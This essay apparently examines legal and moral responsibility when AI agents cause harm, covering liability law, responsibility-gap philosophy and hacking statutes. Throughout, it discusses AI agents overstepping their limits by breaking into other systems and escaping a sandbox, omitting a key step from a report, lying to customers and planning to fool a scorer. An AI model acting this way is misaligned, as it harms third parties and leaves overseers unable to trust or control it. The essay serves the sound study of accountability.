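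That works reasonably well for the July incident. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in May, a different group led the response to the outage in July, and an inquiry could spend months deciding who should have told whom. Someone who wants OpenAI to pay for the damage can skip most of that inquiry and treat the company as a single actor.

It works less well when the people involved work for different companies. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, bugs that programmers accept as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies that own their products but disclaim liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

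Cobbe and colleagues explain how the problem grows when software consists of services that companies rent from one another. A firm may build a product around a second company's model, run it on a third company's servers and sell it to a fourth. Each controls its own part, and typically nobody controls the whole. A firm usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The developer doesn't know all the places where customers use its model, and the deployer doesn't know how the developer trained it, so in many cases nobody knows enough to assess the risks properly. Outsiders often know even less, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of these business relationships as still relatively underdeveloped.

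Companies can agree by contract on who pays if something goes wrong, but large providers typically offer smaller customers standard terms that disclaim liability. A contract also cannot take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it. A law firm quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) warns that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators".

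A review in the online journal Jotwell credits Cobbe and colleagues with overturning a common assumption behind proposed regulations, that some entity always has the power to control the system. Their argument is mostly conceptual, though, and it does not fit the largest incident of 2026 well, because in that July incident OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user.

A more serious limitation here is that the remedies proposed for the problem of many hands mostly involve sharing information, such as tracking data flows or requiring AI companies to know their customers. These would help when one company has a fact that another needs. But in the careful-developer case, the developer, the hospital group and the supplier could share everything they knew and still not discover what the model was pursuing.

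Reed and colleagues come closer to this case by describing failures that arise from the interaction of several parties' choices, "all of which are reasonable on their own terms". They would divide accountability according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The careful developer contributed the most and had the most control, so it would probably be held most accountable. But it did not know of the aim and had no known way to prevent the harm. The method can show who was closest to the problem without showing that anyone did something wrong.

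### Rules against blaming the machine

Courts, regulators and legislators have been much more decisive about Nissenbaum's third barrier, the habit of blaming the computer. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, reasoning that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output becomes responsible for it.

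*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case of this kind. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the airline had to answer for its chatbot's words as it would for anything else on its website, despite its argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The passenger, who claimed negligent misrepresentation, won about C$650 in damages because the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If the airline had taken such care, it could have won the case even after losing the argument about the separate entity. The decision carries limited weight as a precedent because it came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals largely with small claims and does not bind other courts.

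In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries that accompany its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defenses that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On this view, Google is like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, rather than a telephone company, which carries other people's words.

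Schneier calculates that, at an error rate of about 10%, Google would produce 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure is presumably lower. Most errors are harmless, and he hopes that liability will push Google to invest until harmful ones become very rare. This could well work for ordinary errors, since Google can measure how often its summaries are wrong and pay to improve them. Liability would be harder to use against a hidden aim that no test detects.

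California has gone furthest in writing the rule into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from offering as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". That wording, which also appears in the OECD's definition, seems broad enough to include a model with an aim nobody gave it.

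Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, was concerned about a different danger. Her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), quotes her on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

The law is narrower than PYMNTS makes it sound when it reports that defendants cannot argue "that the AI itself caused the harm". The statute expressly allows any other affirmative defense (a reason a defendant should escape liability even if the plaintiff's account is true), "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Krell introduced it that January, contained no such list. According to a Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025), amendments of September 2 clarified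 the bill's effect on certain defenses and evidence. This suggests that legislators did not want to make companies liable regardless of how careful they had been. Mondaq's legal commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The defense that AB 316 forbids could be hard to distinguish from the ones it permits. A developer may not argue that its model acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and in a case of misalignment much of the same evidence would support both arguments. The law most plausibly rules out the argument that the model's own choice broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. A court may accept that argument when the choice was a person's, for example by deciding that a burglar's choice to enter through an unlocked door breaks the chain between the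 tenant who carelessly left it unlocked and the theft. Under AB 316, a developer could not easily make the same argument about a model's choice to break into a network.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personality and hold humans and companies responsible for the harm AI systems do. A bill like this would stop a company from shifting blame onto a machine that owns nothing. But sentience, the capacity to feel, has little bearing on whether a system pursues a goal. A chess program presumably feels nothing and still plays to win, and a model could pursue a goal of zero open fault reports without any feelings about them.

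### The careful developer as a defendant

If the injured patients sue in California, AB 316 covers both the developer of the model and the hospital group that used it. Neither may defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

The patients still have to prove their case. The Senate analysis of AB 316 restates California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The developer would describe its tests, outside evaluators and monitoring, and argue that no one could have predicted this particular break-in, all of which AB 316 permits. The patients will probably lose unless they persuade the court that the whole industry's standards were too low or find a legal claim that doesn't depend on carelessness.

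The same rules work much better in the warned-deployer case. AB 316 allows the developer to produce its letter as evidence of the hospital group's fault, and the hospital group cannot argue in its defense that the model acted by itself.

The buyer of the crashed car is somewhere in between. A court that followed the German approach could treat the agent's lie as the dealership's own statement, which would at least settle who made it. The reasoning in *Moffatt* would help less, because the buyer would also have to show that the dealership had been careless. That might be hard, since its agent already had the correct record and instructions to be honest.

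Data protection law appears to avoid the need to prove carelessness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory their reasons for failing do not matter. But Reed and colleagues find that, in practice, regulators issue guidance, treat organisations that follow it more leniently, and struggle to justify stringent penalties for an isolated failure in a well-run system. They call the resulting standard "due diligence". It is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty, and a careful developer would have a good chance of meeting it.

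## The responsibility gap in moral philosophy

A court can clear the careful developer without deciding whether the company deserves blame. The injured patients may well feel somebody must be at fault, and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether that feeling is justified when a machine has learned its own behavior. Much of the debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a short article whose examples include a Mars vehicle, a lift and a robot dog.

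### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control in his sense, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives in light of them. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

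Learning machines upset this arrangement. Programmers can't tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and if the machine goes on learning in use, its surroundings shape it in ways that neither they nor the operator can predict. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has better information than a supervisor would. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular failure, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the company responsible for it.

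The argument has roughly this form:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack foresight and control over some of its particular acts.
3. The machine is not a fitting target for blame either.
4. So for some harmful acts, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so the gap will widen. His point about the opacity of neural networks closely fits the careful-developer case, but his point about learning in use doesn't apply there, because the model acquired its aim during training.

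The argument depends heavily on the word "particular" in the second premise. The lift company can't know which executive will get stuck, but it can know that some lifts will strand some people. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. This reply is too quick, because most people would still blame someone who fired a gun into the air over a crowded town with no idea whom the bullet would hit. In another footnote, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers.

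### Weapons, punishment and two kinds of explanation

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for a threat, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

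Sparrow would blame the programmers of an autonomous weapon for its wrongful attacks only if they had been negligent. If they told the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And the more a system makes its own choices, the more blaming its programmers resembles blaming parents for what their adult children do. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. That works for artillery, since an officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will miss, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. Since he believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

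Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because most people would blame an officer who sent armed children into a village for giving deadly power to someone he could not control. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for sending the children but not for each killing. The same distinction matters for AI developers.

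The model in the careful-developer case is more like Sparrow's aircraft than Matthias's lift, because it did harm in pursuit of an aim. It arguably has what the legal scholar Neha Jain calls strong autonomy, the capacity to act "for reasons that are internal to it and in light of its own experience" (quoted in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is about cases where a robot causes harm and no one deserves punishment for it. Danaher cites experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley which suggest that people punish according to what they think a wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they favor deterrence. He expects people to look for a culprit as robots cause more harm. But he holds that a person deserves punishment only for harm they intended or caused through recklessness or gross negligence, and a robot's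 makers will often have done neither. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

Danaher admits that a strict believer in deserved punishment could deny that this is a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that when the law offers people no culprit, they may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. He points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were dissatisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished. The patients' families might react similarly to a fine on an AI company.

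Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has treated several distinct problems as one. Matthias described a *culpability* gap, in which nobody deserves blame. A *moral accountability* gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A *public accountability* gap opens when citizens don't get the explanations that public bodies owe them. In some US states, for example, private contractors could not or would not explain faults in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. An *active responsibility* gap exists when the people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

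In the careful-developer case there seems to be both a culpability gap and a moral accountability gap, since the hospital group's staff can't explain why their system switched off the supplier's machine. There is no obvious gap in active responsibility, because the developer looked hard for dangers. In the warned-deployer case, by contrast, it is easy to say who deserves blame, and the failure was in active responsibility, because the hospital group knew what it had to do and didn't do it.

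### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Peter Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that people can be to blame for what an AI system does even if its behavior was unpredictable. For example, an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures bystanders. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a situation. By this standard, the attack on Hugging Face probably left no gap, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and resumed the evaluations anyway.

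Königs asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done the damage and is blameless only because the machine was autonomous. He can reply that the careful-developer case is not such an example, since a boilermaker who had taken every known precaution would also be blameless if the boiler burst. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make the same comparison with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. If the careful developer is like a careful bridge builder, the model's autonomy is not what makes the developer blameless.

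One difference is that the break-in would have been a serious wrong if a person had done it. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Königs quotes in a footnote, defines a responsibility gap as a case where a very simple kind of agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human who had done the same would have been. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human one imagines, and in what circumstances. Here, both are easy to specify. A technician who broke into the supplier's network against instructions, switched off the machine and left this out of the morning report would clearly deserve blame. No such comparison is available for a bridge. So the case contains a gap, although a much narrower one than Matthias had in mind.

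Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a different objection to the bridge comparison. Simpson and Müller ask for a risk of failure "as low as technologically feasible", which in practice could let engineers decide when they have done enough. Courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define good medical practice, because a profession's standards may serve its own interests. The same concern applies to an AI company that is careful by its competitors' standards.

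Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates a gap and treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. On this kind of view, much depends on what people do after the injury. The developer could explain what it knows, apologise and retrain the model, and the patients could decide whether that was good enough. A decent company would probably do these things, but they don't show that anyone deserves blame, which is what Matthias and Danaher were asking about.

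Königs also doubts that a gap would matter much if it existed. He rejects the usual fear that developers will become careless if nobody can blame them, because gaps arise only where people took care, and careless people remain open to blame, damages and punishment. He is right about carelessness, but his argument is weak on the reasons a developer has to do more than due care requires. If running every known test makes a company blameless, fear of blame gives it no reason to invent a new test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make much the same complaint about Simpson and Müller.

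Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that the meaning of the words rules out a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved. This settles little, since Königs could choose another word and ask again whether anyone should worry. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by contrast, welcomes some gaps, because when every option involves some moral loss, leaving the choice to a machine can relieve a person of a heavy burden. The careful-developer case offers no such benefit, because nobody wanted the model to decide whether patients got their medicines.

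### Blame for the release

Someone can grant that the developer could not foresee the break-in and still blame it for releasing a powerful agent when it knew that such models sometimes acquire aims nobody gave them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this view of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough. They find it harder to blame the engineers, who have less influence over such decisions. This reply is compatible with Matthias's first premise, because the developer did have control over the release.

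Danaher rejects a version of this reply. He points out that people don't treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless whenever someone misuses one, and he thinks it unfair to blame designers for behavior beyond their reasonable expectations. The comparison with misuse doesn't help the careful developer, since nobody misused its model. The developer had also warned customers of the general risk, so the behavior wasn't wholly beyond its expectations.

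But taking a known risk isn't always wrong. Surgeons operate knowing that some patients will die. Whether the release was reckless depends on how likely serious harm was, how bad it would be, and how much good the model did. A model that kept hospital computers running, and so prevented many more injuries than it caused, might have been worth releasing. Even then, the patients who lost their medicines could object that they bore the risk for other people's benefit, since their hospital had no connection to the model. Surgical patients at least consent to the operation and hope to gain from it.

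This reply also changes who is to blame. If the wrong lay in the release, the developer committed it before any patient was hurt. A competitor that released an equally risky model with the same knowledge did the same wrong, even if its model never harmed anyone. People tend to blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely, so luck may affect blame. Still, anyone who blames the careful developer for the release should be about as critical of the rest of the industry. They can also say that the company should have withheld the model.

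### Accepting responsibility in advance

Himmelreich disputes the claim that commanders lack control over the harm an autonomous weapon does, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. An officer who doesn't choose every target still has some control over whether a weapon kills people, because the officer can decide not to use it. The hospital group had similar control over its agent. But an officer who sends out a weapon expects it to kill, while the hospital group thought it was installing something to repair its computers.

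Danaher discusses a proposal to extend command responsibility to companies. Senior managers would know before a release that they would answer for whatever their robots did, which should make them more cautious and would make it less unfair to blame them later. He is wary because of the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A chief executive who did not know that the company's model had a hidden aim would be in a similar position, although the executive, unlike Yamashita, would have agreed to the rule beforehand.

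Perhaps a volunteer would be a fairer choice. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener agrees that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI but rejects the idea that commanders can accept blame in advance. Kiener seems right, since an innocent person who confesses to a theft doesn't become the thief. If the AI company's chief executive had promised to answer for the model, the patients could question the executive and perhaps demand an apology, but the promise would not make the executive guilty of the break-in.

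### The moral crumple zone

When people can't find anyone who deserves blame, they may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

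Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber car that ran over a pedestrian when its sensing system failed. The car was driving in automated mode with an operator on board. They observe that the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control and so focused on the operator. The case is an imperfect example of a responsibility gap, because the operator was there to watch the road and had some control. The people who designed the sensing system and decided to test it on public roads also had some control.

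People can also blame the machine for poor reasons. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, which Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher thinks the explanations should have made no difference. He worries that manufacturers could design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserve.

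In the careful-developer case, the most likely crumple zone is the hospital technician who read the model's morning summary and noticed nothing wrong. An inquiry could easily conclude that the technician "failed to supervise" the agent, although the summary left out the one step that mattered. The technician on duty could also become the crumple zone in the warned-deployer case. The managers who ignored the developer's letter deserve blame, but a hospital group that wanted to protect them could discipline the technician instead.

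### Compensation without blame

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and he writes that manufacturers of learning machines can't be held morally responsible "or liable". But the two don't always go together, even in everyday life. A guest who trips over a rug and breaks a vase will often offer to pay for it, and the host can accept without thinking that the guest did anything wrong. Königs separates blame from a moral duty to pay for damage, and doubts that making blameless people pay is always unjust.

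Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close than gaps in punishment. The law can impose strict liability, make one party pay for the acts of another, or compensate victims from a common insurance fund. In Matthias's example of shared costs, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss, as it often does through taxes and insurance.

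None of these arrangements requires proof that the careful developer foresaw the break-in, but people can still disagree about which is fairest. The developer chose to run the risk and made money from it, while the patients did neither, which is a reason to make the developer pay even if it did nothing wrong. A public fund would compensate the patients just as well, but taxpayers who had no say in the release would share the cost.

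Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much of such schemes. A rich company may pay and carry on as before, and a rule that applies only after proven harm does nothing about risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody. Payment also leaves the gap in explanation open, since the developer could cover the patients' treatment for life without finding out why fault reports had come to influence its model's behavior.

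## Intent: wrongs and crimes that require a guilty mind

The careful developer could pay for the patients' treatment without anyone blaming it, but a court could convict it of hacking only if it had a guilty mind. Fraud has the same requirement. When a model deceives someone or breaks into a network without being told to, the people who might be held responsible usually didn't know it was happening.

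### Four states of mind

American criminal lawyers usually distinguish four mental states, following the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state criminal laws. Suppose a man pushes a heavy flowerpot off his balcony and it injures a pedestrian. He acted with purpose if he was aiming at her. He acted with knowledge if he only wanted to get rid of the pot but knew it was practically certain to hit her. He was reckless if he knew that people often walk there and pushed it without looking, and negligent if he never thought about the street although any sensible person would have. Tort lawyers use "negligence" more broadly, for any failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the risk.

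According to an article in Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that the defendant knew it was unlawful.

Fraud, battery and hacking usually require purpose, knowledge or recklessness because the outward act can be innocent. A salesman who repeats a false mileage figure may be committing fraud if he knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, but not if he believes it. A passenger who stumbles into someone on a train does not commit battery, which requires an intention to make contact or practical certainty that contact will follow.

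Nobody in the careful-developer case had any of these states of mind about the break-in. The developer knew that models sometimes acquire hidden aims, but recklessness means ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the developer did everything it could to reduce this one. The hospital group in the warned-deployer case was probably reckless, since it read the letter and carried on. In the used-car case, the dealership had told its agent to be honest, so nobody there knew of the lie or was indifferent to the truth.

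### Hacking law and the July attack

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under its most relevant provision, as Mondaq summarises it, a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Most of these elements are easy to establish for the attack on Hugging Face. Practically any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, Hugging Face had not authorised anyone to use the stolen credentials, and the agents downloaded private code. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the CFAA would likely prohibit these actions if a human performed them.

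It is harder to decide whose access it was and who intended it. OpenAI's staff started the agents on OpenAI's computers, so a prosecutor could argue that the access was OpenAI's. There is an old precedent for treating software this way. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that copied itself onto thousands of computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he had not meant to do any damage. OpenAI's staff, however, meant the agents to break only into test software inside a sandbox.

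Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. At least one agent came close to meeting this test, since it wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". But no human at OpenAI knew about the break-in until it was over. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

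Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that the published reports would read "like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". OpenAI itself could then be criminally liable too, because US courts attribute to a company the crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and no employee had that intent here. Some courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but that would not help much in this case, because the missed warnings of May and June concerned agents reaching the internet, and nobody had yet heard of an attack on Hugging Face.

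Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that this defense works only once. Now that agents have broken into other companies' systems several times, he argues, a developer can hardly say that it didn't know they could. His argument has some merit, especially against a company that runs huge numbers of agents. A developer with 20,000 agents might be practically certain that at least one will break in somewhere, and practical certainty normally counts as knowledge. But courts have been reluctant to treat statistical certainty this way. A builder who starts work on a skyscraper can be nearly sure that someone will get hurt, but that isn't considered battery. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law accordingly limits this kind of knowledge to harm to a particular person or a small group. Kajunju's argument better supports a finding of recklessness, which the CFAA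 recognises only in part. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage after breaking in, but only if they broke in intentionally.

The British Computer Misuse Act leads to much the same result, although the attack took place in the United States and a British court would probably never hear the case. Section 1 requires that a person cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did cause computers to perform functions. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a person who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would be guilty. But OpenAI's staff intended access only to their own test software, which they were entitled to attack.

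Section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, looks more likely to apply because recklessness can be enough and "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done". HSF Kramer doubt that it would apply, because recklessness relates only to the act's effects. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised, and someone who is unaware of the act cannot know that. Mishcon de Reya suggest that the law may have a gap here, and that Parliament may have to decide whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

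Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that these statutes rest on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. The managers in the warned-deployer case ignored a danger they knew about, but they did not intend any access, so they would probably escape liability under hacking law, as would the careful developer.

Other cases about AI agents have not raised this difficulty. In a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the lawyer Jeff Wu discusses a March 2026 injunction that stopped Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop. Those customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, so the dispute was about whose permission it needed.

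*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the Hugging Face attack. However, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a civil suit against OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A civil court requires less certainty than a criminal one, but the California law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer, so proving a guilty mind is likely to be a problem in this case too.

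### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School propose avoiding the problem by not looking for intent. They point out that many legal rules depend on a state of mind that present AI programs don't have, at least not in the way humans do. If courts applied these rules unchanged, a company could escape liability by giving a job to a program instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin would treat the program as a source of risk and judge the people and companies behind it by objective standards, mainly whether they took reasonable care to reduce that risk. They argue that replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

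In the United States, a senator who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A chatbot that invents a bribery conviction for the senator arguably has no such state of mind, and its developer has never seen the sentence. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would examine whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to stop the model from inventing such claims.

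The approach would suit the July attack well. A court could ignore what the agents intended and consider why OpenAI had run them without its usual monitoring. The approach would help the careful developer's victims less, because that developer would meet almost any standard of reasonable care. Courts and companies may also treat every unintended act as the same kind of malfunction, although plain error and misalignment call for different precautions.

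Ramakrishnan, who cites Ayres and Balkin, thinks the doubt about intentions is unfounded. He argues that an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense the law needs, and that whether it is conscious is a separate question. The July agents, which planned for days how to fool a scorer, fit this description. In most cases the disagreement has little practical effect, because Ramakrishnan also wants courts to judge developers by the care they took. But it matters for fraud, where he needs a way to tell a lie from other false statements.

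### The remedial black hole

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do what the law would punish as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Weil is more hopeful about what a reformed law could do in his own essay, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). His warning goes too far as a description of the July attack. Ohm told senators that state negligence and product-liability law might apply to such incidents, as might state and federal bans on unfair or deceptive practices. But the warning is accurate about some kinds of harm, for which Ramakrishnan coined the term "remedial black hole".

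His main example is a model that is told to keep a user's online business profitable and decides to defraud an innocent person. The developer was negligent because it did not take due care to prevent this. The victim can't sue anyone for fraud, since no human knew of the lie. A negligence claim against the developer also fails, because there is generally no duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss.

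That rule is old and has sensible reasons behind it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender who relied on their report lost money. The New York court rejected the lender's negligence claim, partly because one careless report could otherwise expose accountants to claims from an unlimited number of people. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the markets. Anyone who invests on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, even if the trader could have foreseen the loss. Under existing doctrine, the negligent developer is in the same position as the trader.

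The same thing can happen when no money is lost. A shop might use a "detention bot" that locks the doors on suspected thieves. If it detains an innocent customer because the developer failed to test it properly, the customer probably has no claim, since most courts recognise false imprisonment only when someone intended it.

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty in negligence law that would require developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. He rejects broader duties. A general duty to avoid emotional distress could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown fond of, and a general duty not to enable fraud could make a programming teacher liable if a pupil later cheats people online.

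He gives several reasons why courts could adopt the duty without legislation. One is that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. This is perhaps the weakest reason, because victims of fraud will rarely have heard of those promises, as he largely concedes. A better reason is that developers create an agent's tendencies, whereas employers hire people who already have theirs. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise a dishonest employee, although the loss was purely financial. But the court relied on the fact that the employee's past conduct had given the bank reason to suspect him, so the precedent is most useful against a developer whose model has already lied or cheated in tests.

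Legislators have already used similar wording. Ramakrishnan notes that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to plan for models that act without meaningful human oversight in ways that would amount to certain crimes if a human did the same.

Comparing agents with humans may become difficult as agents become less like them. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that judges and jurors will have to decide whether actions that no human could have taken would have broken the law if a human had taken them. Its examples include agents that erase their own memory or communicate in artificial languages. The July attack already comes close to raising this problem. When one of about 1,200 agents posts "GO" and another takes it for permission, it isn't obvious which human conspiracy is comparable. The case of the used-car agent is much easier, since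 a human salesman could have told the same lie.

Under the new duty, the buyer could recover the $4,000 from the developer if the developer had been careless, for example by never testing whether its sales agent lied to customers. Few people would bring such a lawsuit over $4,000, so the duty would deter developers mainly if many buyers could sue together. The new duty would not help the hospital patients. Their injuries are physical, so the careful developer already owes them a duty of care, but they would struggle to show that it breached that duty.

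### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On October 1, 2026, the day after Ohm testified, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a different test for each group.

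An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This wording is odd because it applies recklessness to the agent and knowledge to the human. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a simpler rule that would make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The difference would matter to the hospital group in the warned-deployer case. The group knew that the model sometimes interfered with other machines, which is enough for recklessness, but a defense lawyer could argue that it didn't know the model would do so at this hospital.

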